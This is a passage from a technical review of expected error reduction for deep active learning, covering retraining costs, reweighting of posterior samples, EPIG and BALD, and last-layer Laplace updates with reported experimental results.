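Mohamadi and colleagues tried actual retraining on the handwritten digits, with 15 passes through the data for each candidate. They used only each candidate's most likely label, and scored the candidate by how much the network's predictions would change, not by expected error. Retraining took more than 100 times as long as their approximation, which replaces the network with a linear model, and produced less accurate classifiers. They attribute the lower accuracy to the difficulty of training a network fully for every candidate, and suggest that proper look-ahead might need several training runs for each. Ten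 runs apiece would bring the total for CIFAR-10 to 4 million training runs.

### Continuing from the old weights

A program could save most of the work by keeping the current network and training it a little longer with the new label included. In Tscheschner and colleagues' Tiny-ImageNet experiments, an ordinary network needed 63 passes through the data to reach the required training accuracy, and 3.3 more to reach it again when training continued. At that rate, 400,000 trainings would take about as much work as 21,000 from scratch, though this is only a rough guide because the experiments added no new labels.

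Continued training also gives every candidate the same starting point, which should remove some of the noise. *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (2023) used it to check its estimates of each example's influence. Even this took so much computation that the paper tested only a random sample of the examples.

Scoring an example by continued training may misjudge its effect on a final network that is trained from scratch. A large network can fit the same labels with many different settings of its weights, and the settings it reaches depend on where it starts. Tscheschner and colleagues restart from the initial weights in every round, because a network first trained on a smaller dataset can carry a bias from it. They cite a 2020 paper by Ash and Adams for this and do not measure the bias themselves.

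Mohamadi and colleagues prove that the two procedures give the same predictions for infinitely wide networks trained to completion with squared-error loss. They also note that networks of practical width can behave quite differently. The proof therefore supports continued training as an approximation, but doesn't show how accurate it is for a particular network.

### Unreliable probabilities and missing counts

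Even if a program could retrain every network instantly and without noise, expected error reduction would still rely on the networks' own probabilities. A calibrated classifier is right 70% of the time when it gives its prediction a probability of 0.7, but single networks are often poorly calibrated. Earlier studies that Jordan reviews found that ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, were better calibrated than the individual networks.

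An overconfident network causes the same problem that naive Bayes did for Roy and McCallum. Their remedy, averaging three classifiers, would require 1.2 million training runs per query for networks on CIFAR-10.

Another remedy, temperature scaling, divides a network's class scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Choosing the constant requires labelled examples that the network has not trained on, and these are scarce in active learning. UHerding, a query strategy from 2025, sets some labelled examples aside, trains a network on the rest to find the constant, and then trains again on all of them. Doing this for every candidate and label would double the 400,000 training runs. Tscheschner and colleagues left this step out of their comparison so that no strategy would need an extra training run. In their smallest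 CIFAR-100 test, which began with 200 labels for 100 classes, setting aside a tenth of the labels would have left 20 images for estimating the constant.

Probabilistic active learning has a different problem. It needs a count of the labels near each candidate, which a deep network does not provide. Each label affects weights that the network uses for every input, so a candidate's neighbourhood has no natural boundary.

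A program could count similar labelled examples using the network's learned features, as Kottke and colleagues suggest. The counts would depend on the quality of these features, which are poor when there are few labels and change whenever the network retrains. Jung and colleagues found signs of this problem with K-Centers, which chooses examples whose features are far from those of the labelled ones. K-Centers came last of nine strategies on recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They attribute this result to unreliable features in the early rounds. Features learned beforehand from unlabelled data might work better.

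### Choosing a batch

Since retraining after every label is slow and one label hardly changes a network, deep active learning usually requests labels in batches. Mussmann and colleagues requested 2,500 at a time on CIFAR-10. An exact look-ahead strategy would then have to compare whole batches, because the value of one image depends on which others are in the batch. With $N$ candidates, $C$ classes and batches of size $b$, the number of trainings is

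$$\binom{N}{b} \times C^b.$$

There are about 800 million possible batches of two, each with 100 possible combinations of labels, so exact look-ahead would require about 80 billion trainings. For $b = 2{,}500$, the number of possible batches alone has about 4,060 digits.

The simplest alternative is to score each candidate separately and take the top $b$. This tends to select near-duplicates, because nearly identical images get nearly identical scores. In the example with 21 documents, under log loss, a batch of twelve would come entirely from the cluster, while a program that chose one document at a time would switch to the isolated document after eight or nine labels.

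Jung and colleagues tested a partial remedy with BALD, a strategy that picks examples on which randomly altered copies of the network make confident but conflicting predictions. They used BALD to shortlist twice as many examples as they needed, then kept those least similar to one another. They compared strategies by winning rate, the share of rounds in which one was significantly more accurate than another. The extra step raised BALD's average winning rate against the standard strategies from 30% to 52% on CIFAR-10 and from 40% to 52% on the heart recordings. But it lowered the rate from 47% to 36% on CIFAR-100, and from 43% to around 30% on CIFAR-10 with a different network.

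Duplicates may therefore matter less in some datasets than in others. Mohamadi and colleagues chose the highest-scoring examples without checking for variety and found that this worked well. They scored a random subset of the pool in each round, which probably helped, since a small subset contains fewer near-copies of any one image.

### Labelling time against computing time

In 2001, Roy and McCallum could defend their method's computing time because their program usually chose a document in under a second, while a person needed at least 30 seconds to label it.

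For deep networks, by contrast, training takes longer than labelling. One training in the CIFAR-10 set-up would take about seven and a half minutes on Jung and colleagues' laptop, 15 times as long as labelling a document. Finishing all 400,000 trainings in the 30 seconds it takes to label a document would require about six million such laptops. Labelling can also be quicker than it was for Roy and McCallum's single reader. Mohamadi and colleagues describe projects that send examples to a standing group of annotators and get answers back promptly, so training is the slow part.

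Exact look-ahead is easier to justify when labels come from expensive experts, but it is still impractical over the whole pool. Suppose a specialist charges \$300 an hour and takes five minutes per image, so each label costs \$25. If a machine as fast as the laptop rents for 50 cents an hour, the roughly 50,000 machine hours needed for each query would cost about \$25,000. Each query would have to save about 1,000 labels to break even.

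The cut-down version with 250 candidates would cost about \$16 per query, which is less than the label itself, and would finish in under eight minutes on 250 machines. At these prices, Roy and McCallum's argument still holds if each query saves at least one label. Noise is a stronger objection than cost, because the cut-down version trains only one network per candidate, and a single training run cannot distinguish a useful label from a lucky run. Averaging 50 runs per candidate would raise the cost to about \$800 per query.

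Lambert and colleagues' argument holds best where each observation takes a long time and the model updates exactly. They work on computer simulations of physical processes, where a single run can take several dozen hours. Spending minutes choosing the next run is then easy to justify, and a Gaussian process can calculate the effect of each option without retraining.

Ordinary query strategies need no extra training. They pass the pool one or more times through the network from the previous round. The table applies the cost formulas from Jung and colleagues and from Tscheschner and colleagues to the first CIFAR-10 round.

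| Strategy | Networks trained to score the pool | Image passes |
|---|---|---|
| Margin sampling | 0 | 40,000 |
| K-Centers | 0 | 45,000, plus comparisons between images |
| BALD with five altered copies | 0 | 200,000 |
| Exact expected error reduction | 400,000 | 1.2 trillion |

Jung and colleagues also timed complete runs on CIFAR-10, stopping each when it reached 80% accuracy or after an hour. Successful runs used more than 20,000 labels and 26 to 35 rounds of training, and took an average of 28 minutes with K-Centers, 39 with margin sampling and 55 with BALD. These averages are uncertain because only two to four of the twelve runs with each strategy reached 80% in time.

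Some ordinary strategies take a lot of computation too. BADGE selects a varied batch by comparing how each candidate would change the network's last layer, and on several of Mussmann and colleagues' datasets it had not finished after 14 days. Even retraining once per round takes enough computation that Tscheschner and colleagues tried to reduce it. They removed up to 95% of the network's weights as the rounds went on, and calculated that this would save 40 to 60% of the computation with little loss of accuracy.

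## Replacing retraining with a set of sampled models

Exact look-ahead takes 400,000 training runs to choose one example to label on CIFAR-10, but the score uses only the retrained networks' predictions on the evaluation set. A program can estimate those predictions from a set of models that all fit the labels seen so far but make different predictions where those labels don't determine the answer. To simulate adding a new label, it gives more weight to the models that predicted that label, then averages the predictions again. Mussmann and colleagues used this method to apply expected error reduction to deep networks.

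Statisticians call these models posterior samples because they come from the posterior, the distribution describing how plausible each model is given the labels. One way to get them is to train an ensemble of networks from different starting weights or on different parts of the data. Another, Monte Carlo dropout, needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, and leaving it on at prediction time produces a slightly different network on each pass. Mussmann and colleagues drew 100 samples this way.

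### Reweighting the samples

Let $p_t(y \mid x)$ be the probability that sample $t$ gives to label $y$ for candidate $x$. The $T$ samples start with equal weights. If the candidate's label turns out to be $y$, Bayes' rule changes the weights to

$$w_t = \frac{p_t(y \mid x)}{\sum_s p_s(y \mid x)},$$

and the new prediction for an evaluation example $x'$ is $\sum_t w_t\, p_t(y' \mid x')$.

Suppose two sampled models give the candidate post probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 of being about baseball, and give an evaluation post probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The average is 0.5 for both posts, so the entropy of the evaluation post is 0.693 nats. If the annotator labels the candidate "baseball", the models' weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the evaluation post's probability rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the label is "hockey", the probability falls to 0.26. The entropy is 0.573 nats in both cases,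 so the expected gain is 0.120 nats.

The two possible predictions, 0.74 and 0.26, average back to 0.5. This always happens with reweighting, because it applies Bayes' rule exactly to the samples. The expected gain from a label is therefore never negative, although it could be with the Parzen window classifier.

### What one label reveals about another

The program doesn't need to calculate the weights. It needs only the joint probability of each pair of labels, which it gets by averaging over the samples:

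$$P(y, y') = \frac{1}{T} \sum_t p_t(y \mid x)\, p_t(y' \mid x')$$

In the example, the probability is 0.37 that both posts are about baseball, 0.37 that both are about hockey, and 0.13 for each mixed pair. Dividing 0.37 by the candidate's overall baseball probability of 0.5 gives 0.74 again.

Write $Y$ for the candidate's unknown label and $Y'$ for the evaluation example's. Under log loss, the expected entropy that remains after learning $Y$ is

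$$H(Y' \mid Y) = H(Y, Y') - H(Y),$$

where $H(Y, Y')$ is the entropy of the pair. In the example this is 1.266 − 0.693 = 0.573. The entropy before the label, $H(Y')$, is the same for every candidate, so the candidate with the lowest expected log loss is also the one with the highest value of

$$\sum_{x'} I(Y; Y') = \sum_{x'} \left[ H(Y) + H(Y') - H(Y, Y') \right].$$

$I(Y;Y')$ is the mutual information between the two labels, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about one from learning the other. Under log loss, expected error reduction therefore chooses the candidate whose label has the most mutual information with the individual evaluation labels, summed over the evaluation examples.

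Each sampled network has to keep the same units switched off for both examples. If the program switched off a new random set for every example, the two probabilities in each product would vary independently. The joint probabilities would then approach the products of the separate ones, and the estimated mutual information would fall to near zero, leaving only sampling noise.

For zero-one loss, the program finds the largest joint probability for each label the candidate could have, then adds these up. This version has the usual drawback that a label scores zero unless it could change a prediction.

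### Information about the parameters

BALD, proposed in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), measures how much information a candidate's label is expected to give about the model's parameters $\theta$. The score is the entropy of the sampled models' average prediction for the candidate minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. In the example, this gives 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. The score is high when the sampled models are individually confident but disagree with each other.

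Paplhám and colleagues show that BALD is also the log-loss regret the learner expects at the candidate. They found in experiments that regret poorly predicts which labels help most.

Mussmann and colleagues split BALD into two parts:

$$I(Y; \theta) = I(Y; Y') + I(Y; \theta \mid Y')$$

The first part is the information about the evaluation label, which is 0.120 of the 0.368 nats in the example. The second part, the other 0.248 nats, has no bearing on that label. If both samples had given the evaluation post a probability of 0.8, the first part would have been zero, but the BALD score would still have been 0.368.

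The part of the BALD score that is irrelevant to prediction can grow without limit. Mussmann and colleagues prove this for linear regression, where a larger input reveals more about the slope. Suppose a model has one input, an unknown slope with variance 1 and noise with variance 1, and only predictions at an input of 1 matter. An observation at 10 provides 2.31 nats of information about the slope and 0.342 about the outcome at 1. An observation at 100 provides 4.61 nats about the slope but only 0.347 about the outcome. BALD scores the second observation twice as high, although it is hardly more useful for predicting that outcome.

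### The cost

For each candidate and evaluation example, the program fills in a table of class pairs, adding up all the samples for each cell. The work therefore grows with

$$\text{candidates} \times \text{evaluation examples} \times T \times C^2,$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, Mussmann and colleagues scored 25,000 randomly chosen candidates against 100 evaluation images with 100 samples. That takes 25 billion multiplications, plus about 2.5 million passes of an image through the network, compared with 1.2 trillion training passes for the exact method.

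The number of multiplications grows with the square of the number of classes, so it becomes large when there are many classes. The wildlife photographs have 182 classes, so the same numbers of candidates, evaluation images and samples require 8.3 trillion multiplications.

### Tests on images

Mussmann and colleagues tested the method on seven image datasets, each in two settings, one where the starting images resembled the pool and one where they differed from it. They created this difference in four datasets by starting with the darkest images, and in the other three by using variation in how the images had been collected.

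They repeated each experiment ten times and compared accuracy averaged over the labelling run. They counted one strategy as better than another only if its mean minus one standard deviation was above the other's mean plus one standard deviation. The table gives the results for the log-loss version.

| Compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Entropy, from a single prediction | 7 | 6 | 1 |
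| Entropy, averaged over dropout samples | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| BALD | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| K-Centers | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| Zero-one version | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| BADGE | 0 | 7 | 2 |

This test is strict, so some methods counted as tied may really differ, but many of those differences would be small. On CIFAR-10 without a shift, the log-loss version averaged 81.7%, BALD 81.6%, ordinary entropy 81.7% and random selection 80.7%.

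All four wins over BALD came from the handwritten digits and the wildlife photographs. The margins were 0.4 and 0.6 percentage points without a shift, and 5.9 and 5.0 with one. The wildlife result is good evidence for the method, because the log-loss version reached 85.2% while random selection and BALD both reached about 80%. On the shifted digits, however, the log-loss version did about as well as random selection (92.0% against 91.9%), and beat BALD only because BALD fell to 86.0%.

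BADGE was the strongest competitor. It treats the network's top prediction for a candidate as the true label and calculates the gradient, which shows how that label would change the weights in the last layer. The less confident the network is, the longer the gradient. BADGE then builds a batch one example at a time, choosing at random but favouring examples whose gradients are far from those already in the batch. *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (2019), which introduced BADGE, attributes the method's good results to this mix of uncertainty and variety, but gives an intuitive explanation rather than a proof.

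BADGE beat the log-loss version on the shifted digits (93.3% to 92.0%) and on the shifted tissue samples (97.7% to 96.6%). Ordinary entropy reached 97.6% on the tissue samples, where the log-loss version only matched random selection. Mussmann and colleagues cite earlier research that found this dataset unstable because many of its images come from the same few slides.

The two methods tied in the other seven settings that BADGE completed. BADGE had not finished the remaining five after 14 days. Its computing time grows with the batch size and the length of the gradient, which has an entry for every weight in the last layer.

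### Other losses and varied batches

Tan, Du and Buntine (2021), in *Diversity Enhanced Active Learning with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, had already used reweighting to look ahead with neural networks. Their approach, which *Bayesian Estimate of Mean Proper Scores for Diversity-Enhanced Active Learning* later extended, works with any strictly proper scoring rule. Each rule has a convex function $G$ that measures how good a set of probabilities is expected to be if they are correct. The score is the expected rise in $G$:

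$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'} \left[ \sum_y P(y)\, G\big(p(\cdot \mid x', y)\big) - G\big(p(\cdot \mid x')\big) \right]$$

Here $p(\cdot \mid x', y)$ is the prediction for $x'$ after the candidate receives label $y$. If $G$ is minus the entropy, the score is the mutual information that Mussmann and colleagues use, averaged over the evaluation examples. Tan and colleagues call this CoreLog. CoreMSE corresponds to squared error and sets $G$ to the sum of the squared probabilities minus 1. In the baseball example, this $G$ rises from −0.5 to −0.385, a gain of 0.115.

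They tested both on four collections of text, including news articles, film reviews and medical abstracts. Their samples were five copies of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. They trained each copy on a different random 70% of the labelled texts and used the other 30% to decide when to stop training, so they didn't need a separate set of labels. Each experiment began with only 26 labels.

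The scoring itself took little time. With 100,000 unlabelled news articles, choosing a batch of 50 took 654 seconds with CoreMSE, 649 with entropy and 2,904 with BADGE.

To choose a varied batch, the program lists each candidate's expected effect on every evaluation example. It keeps the candidates with the highest total scores, groups them by these effects into as many clusters as the batch has places, and picks the candidate closest to each cluster's centre. Two texts can therefore share a cluster if they would improve the same predictions, even if they have few words in common. This method worked much better than taking the highest scores, and also better than clustering the texts by the language model's own features.

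CoreMSE and CoreLog ranked above BADGE, BALD and the other strategies. The rankings came from significance tests on five points along each pair of learning curves. Points on the same curve are not independent, so the tests probably overstate how certain the differences are.

Choosing texts in batches of 5 or 10 gave better results than choosing one at a time, which is surprising because a method that chooses one at a time can use every new label immediately. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that looking one label ahead is greedy and not optimal.

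The best loss for estimating future error may not be the best for measuring current uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) derives measures of a model's current uncertainty from different losses. The measure based on zero-one loss consistently did best in the paper's active learning experiments. It scores the uncertainty about the candidate itself, so a candidate can score highly even if labelling it has no prospect of changing the predicted class of any other example.

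### Expected predictive information gain

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, reach the same quantity by starting from BALD. They keep the idea of choosing the most informative label, but measure information about predictions instead of parameters:

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_*} \left[ I(Y; Y') \right]$$

EPIG stands for expected predictive information gain, and $p_*$ is the distribution of inputs on which people will use the model. The EPIG paper traces the idea to David MacKay, who in 1992 proposed choosing data by how much information they give, on average, about predictions at a fixed set of inputs.

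In practice, the program averages over an evaluation set of sampled target inputs. These can be examples that nobody is allowed to label, such as private records. If no such sample exists, the program can draw targets from the pool. It can also favour pool examples that seem to belong to the classes of interest, if someone knows roughly how common those classes will be.

Bickford Smith and colleagues found that BALD did worse as the pool grew, even when the added examples came from the same source. A larger pool contains more extreme examples, and BALD tends to choose them. In a simple test with two input features and 100,000 candidates, BALD did far worse than random selection, while EPIG remained effective.

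In tests on handwritten digits, EPIG's advantage over BALD was largest when the task was to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits, with annotators marking the other eight "neither". The advantage remained when the program drew its targets from this mixed pool. EPIG also did better on an ordinary balanced pool, but by less. On three smaller datasets, with random forests and dropout networks, it beat or matched BALD.

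Later researchers have changed what the score measures. *Causal-EPIG* (2025) adapts it to estimating how the effect of a treatment differs from one person to another. Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026), in *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, extend it to losses that count some outcomes more than others. For log loss with a weight $w$ for each class, the uncertainty becomes

$$\bar{w}\, H(p_w), \qquad \bar{w} = \sum_k w_k p_k, \qquad p_{w,k} = \frac{w_k p_k}{\bar{w}}.$$

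Suppose a patient has a 2% chance of a disease, and the loss on patients who have it counts 50 times as much. The ordinary entropy is 0.098 nats, but the weighted uncertainty is 1.37, so the program gives much more value to labels that would help settle such cases.

Matching the score to the loss can matter a great deal. In one of Huang and colleagues' regression tests, errors on high outputs counted more. Choosing data to reduce this weighted loss brought it down to 72, compared with 107 from choosing data to reduce ordinary squared error and 343 from random selection. But the data chosen for the weighted loss gave an ordinary squared error of 1.59, worse than the 0.92 from random selection.

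All these scores still measure the effect of only one more label. Mussmann and colleagues show how badly this can fail with an example of 100 candidates whose labels are set by coin tosses, and one evaluation label that records whether the first two tosses differ. Knowing just one of the first two labels doesn't help predict the evaluation label, but knowing both determines it. Every candidate therefore scores zero, and the program chooses at random. *ALINE* (2025) extends EPIG to a whole sequence of queries and trains a policy to choose them.

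### When the right model is missing

Reweighting the samples cannot produce a new model, so in the two-sample example, the evaluation post's probability stays between 0.2 and 0.8 however many labels the program adds. Retraining the network might move it to 0.95.

The problem is worst when every sampled model gives the label a low probability. If they all gave it a probability of 0.01, their weights would stay equal and the predictions would not change. Retraining, however, might change the network considerably, since the label contradicts what it had learned about that candidate.

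In *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives*, Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022) compared reweighting with retraining on handwritten digits. They used 10,000 dropout samples and added five labelled images at a time. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Five added images | Reweighting | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to be informative | −5.7 | +2.0 |
| Chosen at random | 0.0 | +1.8 |

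Reweighting did worst on the informative images, which are the ones a query strategy is meant to find. The test is harder than computing a look-ahead score, because the score accounts for only one hypothetical label at a time and the program retrains the network once it has the real labels. Even a poor estimate of the new predictions can also rank the candidates usefully, as the wildlife photographs suggest. But Kirsch and colleagues used 100 times as many samples as Mussmann and colleagues, and reweighting still did not reproduce the benefit of retraining.

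They expect small ensembles to run out of useful models even sooner. Suppose one network in an ensemble of five gives each of three new labels a probability of 0.9, while the other four give each label 0.3. The first network then has 87% of the weight, and the ensemble predicts almost as a single network would.

Retraining is unnecessary if a model can learn from a label without changing its weights. Tabular foundation models can do this. They are networks trained in advance on many artificial tables, and they predict the labels of new rows from a set of labelled rows given as input, called the context. To test the effect of a possible label, the program adds the example to the context with that label. In *When, Where, How*, Frey (2026) used this to calculate EPIG without posterior samples or retraining, and named the method EPIC. The predictions made after adding each possible label may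 not average to the current prediction, so EPIC measures the fall in entropy from their average, which keeps the score from going negative.

Frey tested EPIC on 20 datasets with up to 100 labels, scoring 64 candidates against as many as 256 target rows in each round. EPIC finished with an average Cohen's kappa (accuracy corrected for chance agreement) of 0.578, compared with 0.549 for a strategy that combines uncertainty and variety and about 0.536 for random selection. The combined strategy was better for roughly the first 60 labels, when the model's predictions were still too poor to guide the choice.

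A much simpler rule finds the target rows about which the model is least certain and labels the pool row nearest to each. It did almost as well as EPIC, with no statistically significant difference, and took 18 seconds per run on the larger datasets instead of 145. Much of EPIC's advantage therefore seems to come from targeting the predictions that matter, and less from calculating how each label would change them.

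For other networks, the program needs an update that can reach weights it has not already sampled. Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Bayesian Updates for Deep Active Learning via Laplace Approximations*, object that reweighting depends too heavily on which samples the program draws, and that ensembles take a lot of time and memory to train. They instead describe the plausible weights of the last layer with a bell-shaped distribution and shift it when a new label arrives.

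## Fixing the features and updating only the last layer

Most layers of a classification network turn an image or text into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer multiplies those features by weights to give each class a score. If the features stay fixed, a new label can change only the last layer, which is a linear classifier. Huseljic and colleagues use this simplification to replace a training run with a few matrix operations.

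Fixing the features also removes the random variation between training runs that makes exact look-ahead unreliable. With fixed features, the log loss plus a penalty on large weights has a single minimum. Training to completion therefore produces the same last layer whatever the starting weights or the order of the images, so any change after adding a label comes from that label.

### A Gaussian around the trained weights

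Suppose a network sorts posts into baseball ($y=1$) and hockey ($y=0$). Let $h$ be a post's feature vector and $w$ the weights of the last layer. The log odds of baseball are $h^\top w$, and the probability is $\sigma(h^\top w)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training the last layer minimises

$$J(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 - \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid h_i, w).$$

The first term expresses a prior belief that each weight is near zero, with a variance of 1. By Bayes' rule, the plausibility of weights $w$ is proportional to $e^{-J(w)}$, so the most plausible weights are the trained weights $\mu$, which minimise $J$.

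The Laplace approximation replaces $J$ with a quadratic curve that has the same minimum and the same curvature there. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard derivation. In a Taylor expansion around $\mu$, the first-order term vanishes because the slope at a minimum is zero, which leaves

$$J(w) \approx J(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-\mu)^\top \Lambda\, (w-\mu).$$

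Here $\Lambda$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. With a quadratic in the exponent, $e^{-J(w)}$ is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma = \Lambda^{-1}$. For this classifier,

$$\Lambda = I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, h_i h_i^\top,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for labelled example $i$. Each labelled example adds curvature in the direction of its features, which narrows the range of plausible weights in that direction.

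Restricting the calculation to the last layer keeps the Hessian small. DINOv2, an image network that Huseljic and colleagues use, has 22 million weights but only 384 features. Its full Hessian would have nearly 500 trillion entries, while the Hessian for a two-class last layer has about 147,000.

### The update for one possible label

The Gaussian now serves as the prior for the next label. Suppose the candidate has features $h$ and a predicted probability $p$, and its label turns out to be $y$. This adds one term, $p(1-p)hh^\top$, to the Hessian. The Woodbury identity, a formula for the inverse of a matrix after a small change, gives the new covariance directly:

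$$\Sigma' = \Sigma - \frac{a}{1 + a v}\,(\Sigma h)(\Sigma h)^\top, \qquad a = p(1-p), \qquad v = h^\top \Sigma h.$$

The quantity $v$ is the variance of the candidate's log odds. The change has rank one, meaning that it is a multiple of one vector times itself. The weights then take one Newton-style step, which scales the slope of the new label's loss by the inverse curvature:

$$\mu' = \mu - \gamma\, \Sigma'(p-y)h = \mu + \gamma\, \frac{y-p}{1+av}\, \Sigma h.$$

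In Newton's method the step size $\gamma$ is 1. Huseljic and colleagues treat it as a hyperparameter and recalculate the covariance at the updated weights.

Like probabilistic active learning, this update accounts for how many labels an estimate is based on. Suppose $n$ posts share a feature vector of length 1, and their labels are split evenly between the two sports. The variance is then $v = 1/(1+n/4)$, or 0.67 for two labels and 0.02 for 200. With $\gamma = 1$, one more baseball label raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.571 after two labels, but only to 0.502 after 200. Counting labels with a uniform prior gives 0.600 and 0.502.

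One step works less well when the label is surprising and the network has little relevant data. For example, if a candidate with a baseball probability of 0.01 and a variance of 20 is labelled "baseball", fully minimising the new loss would raise the probability to 0.72, but one step with $\gamma = 1$ raises it above 0.9999. The step overshoots because the loss has little curvature at the old weights. Reweighting sampled models moves too little instead, because it cannot go beyond the models already sampled.

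### Putting the update into the score

For an evaluation example with features $h'$, the label changes the log odds by the size of the step times $h'^\top\Sigma h$, the covariance between the two examples' log odds. Expected error reduction under log loss therefore chooses the candidate with the lowest value of

$$\sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} p(y \mid x) \sum_{x'} H\!\left( \sigma\!\left( h'^\top \mu + \gamma\, \frac{y-p}{1+av}\; h'^\top \Sigma h \right) \right),$$

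where $H(q)$ is the entropy of a two-class prediction with probability $q$.

This version predicts from the updated weights alone. A program can also average its predictions over the Gaussian, using the new variance of each evaluation example's log odds. Writing $v'$ for the old variance and $c$ for $h'^\top \Sigma h$, the new variance is

$$v' - \frac{c^2}{v + 1/a}.$$

This is the Gaussian process formula with measurement noise of $1/a$ added. The noise is 4 when the candidate's probability is 0.5 and 101 when it is 0.01, so a label the network can already predict does little to reduce the variance. The formula doesn't depend on what the label turns out to be, so the program doesn't need to average over possible labels. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) uses a score of this kind to pick the test question for a language model whose answer should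 most reduce the variance of the performance estimate.

With 512 features, $\Sigma$ has 262,144 entries. Computing $\Sigma h$ takes that many multiplications, and updating the covariance takes about as many again, for a total of roughly 525,000. Inverting the matrix from scratch would take on the order of 134 million.

The score above doesn't use the new covariance, so the program can skip the covariance update while it compares candidates. For each candidate, it computes $\Sigma h$ once for both possible labels, then does 512 multiplications per evaluation example. With 40,000 candidates and 5,000 evaluation examples, that is about 113 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics card can do in seconds, whereas the exact method would need 80,000 training runs.

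A full covariance for 100 classes and 512 features would have 2.6 billion entries, so Huseljic and colleagues approximate it with one 512-by-512 matrix for all classes. They also leave the factor $p(1-p)$ out of the Hessian. The matrix then doesn't depend on the predictions, so a label for an obvious image reduces the covariance as much as a label for an ambiguous one with the same features.

### How closely the update follows retraining

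Huseljic and colleagues tested the update on three image datasets (CIFAR-10, photographs of snacks, and the textures dataset DTD) and three text datasets (encyclopedia entries, banking queries, and requests to a digital assistant). The datasets had 10 to 150 classes. They used DINOv2 for images and BERT, a pretrained language model, for text. In each test, they trained a network on some labeled examples, updated it with more, and compared its accuracy with that of a network retrained on all of them.

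They chose the step size in trials that started with 50 labels and added up to ten. On CIFAR-10 and the encyclopedia entries, a step size of 1 changed the network too little, while 10 brought its accuracy close to that of retraining. On CIFAR-10, 30 could make the network worse. They then used 10 everywhere. Such a large value may be needed partly because the program omits the factor $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25, and so overestimates the curvature and takes smaller steps.

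The comparison with reweighting used 10,000 sets of last-layer weights, drawn from the same Gaussian that the Laplace update started from. Reweighting helped when the network had fewer than 50 labels, but with more labels it helped less and sometimes lowered accuracy. In another test, on the three datasets with the most classes, the networks started with 100 labels and received between 10 and 100 more. The Laplace update kept improving accuracy as labels were added, while reweighting left accuracy below its starting point. The last layer has thousands of weights to adjust, so even 10,000 samples are unlikely to include one close to the weights that retraining would produce.

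Huseljic and colleagues also tried a plain gradient step, which ignores the covariance. It beat reweighting in the test with up to 100 new labels but did worse than the Laplace update, especially on the banking queries and assistant requests. For a network trained on 1,000 images, the gradient step was about 1,700 times as fast as retraining, and the Laplace update gave a similar speedup. The update ran on a CPU, while retraining used a GPU.

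These results support using the update in place of retraining the last layer, but they are weaker evidence that it can replace retraining a whole network. The paper describes training as fine-tuning and doesn't state whether the pretrained layers changed, but those layers probably stayed fixed because the learning rates, 0.01 and 0.1, are so high. The accuracy curves also have no error bars, so small differences are hard to judge.

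Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest score, but expected error reduction under log loss needs good probabilities. In the earlier case with two labels, a step size of 10 would raise the probability to 0.95 instead of 0.57. The two-class formula differs slightly from the one they tested, but a look-ahead program should still choose the step size that best reproduces the retrained network's probabilities.

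### Using the update to choose examples

Huseljic and colleagues used the update in two ways. In the first, the program picks one example, gets its label and updates the last layer before picking the next. It retrains the network only at the end of the batch. Margin sampling did better this way than when it took the highest-scoring examples all at once, particularly in the early rounds. BADGE also improved when the updates replaced its usual method of choosing a varied batch. But the comparison favors the updated strategies because they use each label to choose the next example. A project that sends out whole batches for labeling could not use them in this form.

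The second use was a look-ahead strategy with access to the true labels. In each round it drew 2,000 random batches, updated the last layer with each, and kept the batch that gave the highest accuracy on a validation set. The strategy consistently beat every ordinary strategy in the comparison. The update is therefore accurate enough to distinguish good batches from poor ones when the labels are known. Huseljic and colleagues leave look-ahead without known labels to future work.

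In *BoSS*, Huseljic, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method, retraining the last layer for every batch they considered. They note that this gives more stable estimates than retraining the whole network. It also allows shorter training. Cutting the passes through the data from 200 to 50 changed the average accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and DTD, and cutting them to five lowered it by about 0.6 and 1.1 points, respectively.

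BoSS also normally uses the true labels, but one variant comes closer to expected error reduction by replacing them with probabilities from a model trained on the entire labelled dataset. This worked about as well as the true labels on CIFAR-10 but worse on DTD, a texture dataset. Huseljic, Hahn and colleagues think the pretrained features suit textures poorly, so images of different classes overlap and the model assigns too much probability to wrong labels. A real learner would have far fewer labels for estimating these probabilities.

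Retraining only the last layer is fast enough for exact look-ahead on a shortlist of candidates. In scikit-activeml's tutorial *Deep Active Learning with Frozen Vision Transformer*, which uses DINOv2 features on CIFAR-100, a round of random selection took about 0.05 seconds, including refitting and testing a logistic regression. At that rate, trying all 100 labels for 250 candidates would take about 20 minutes. Doing the same for the full pool of 50,000 images would take nearly three days, so the closed-form update would still be useful there.

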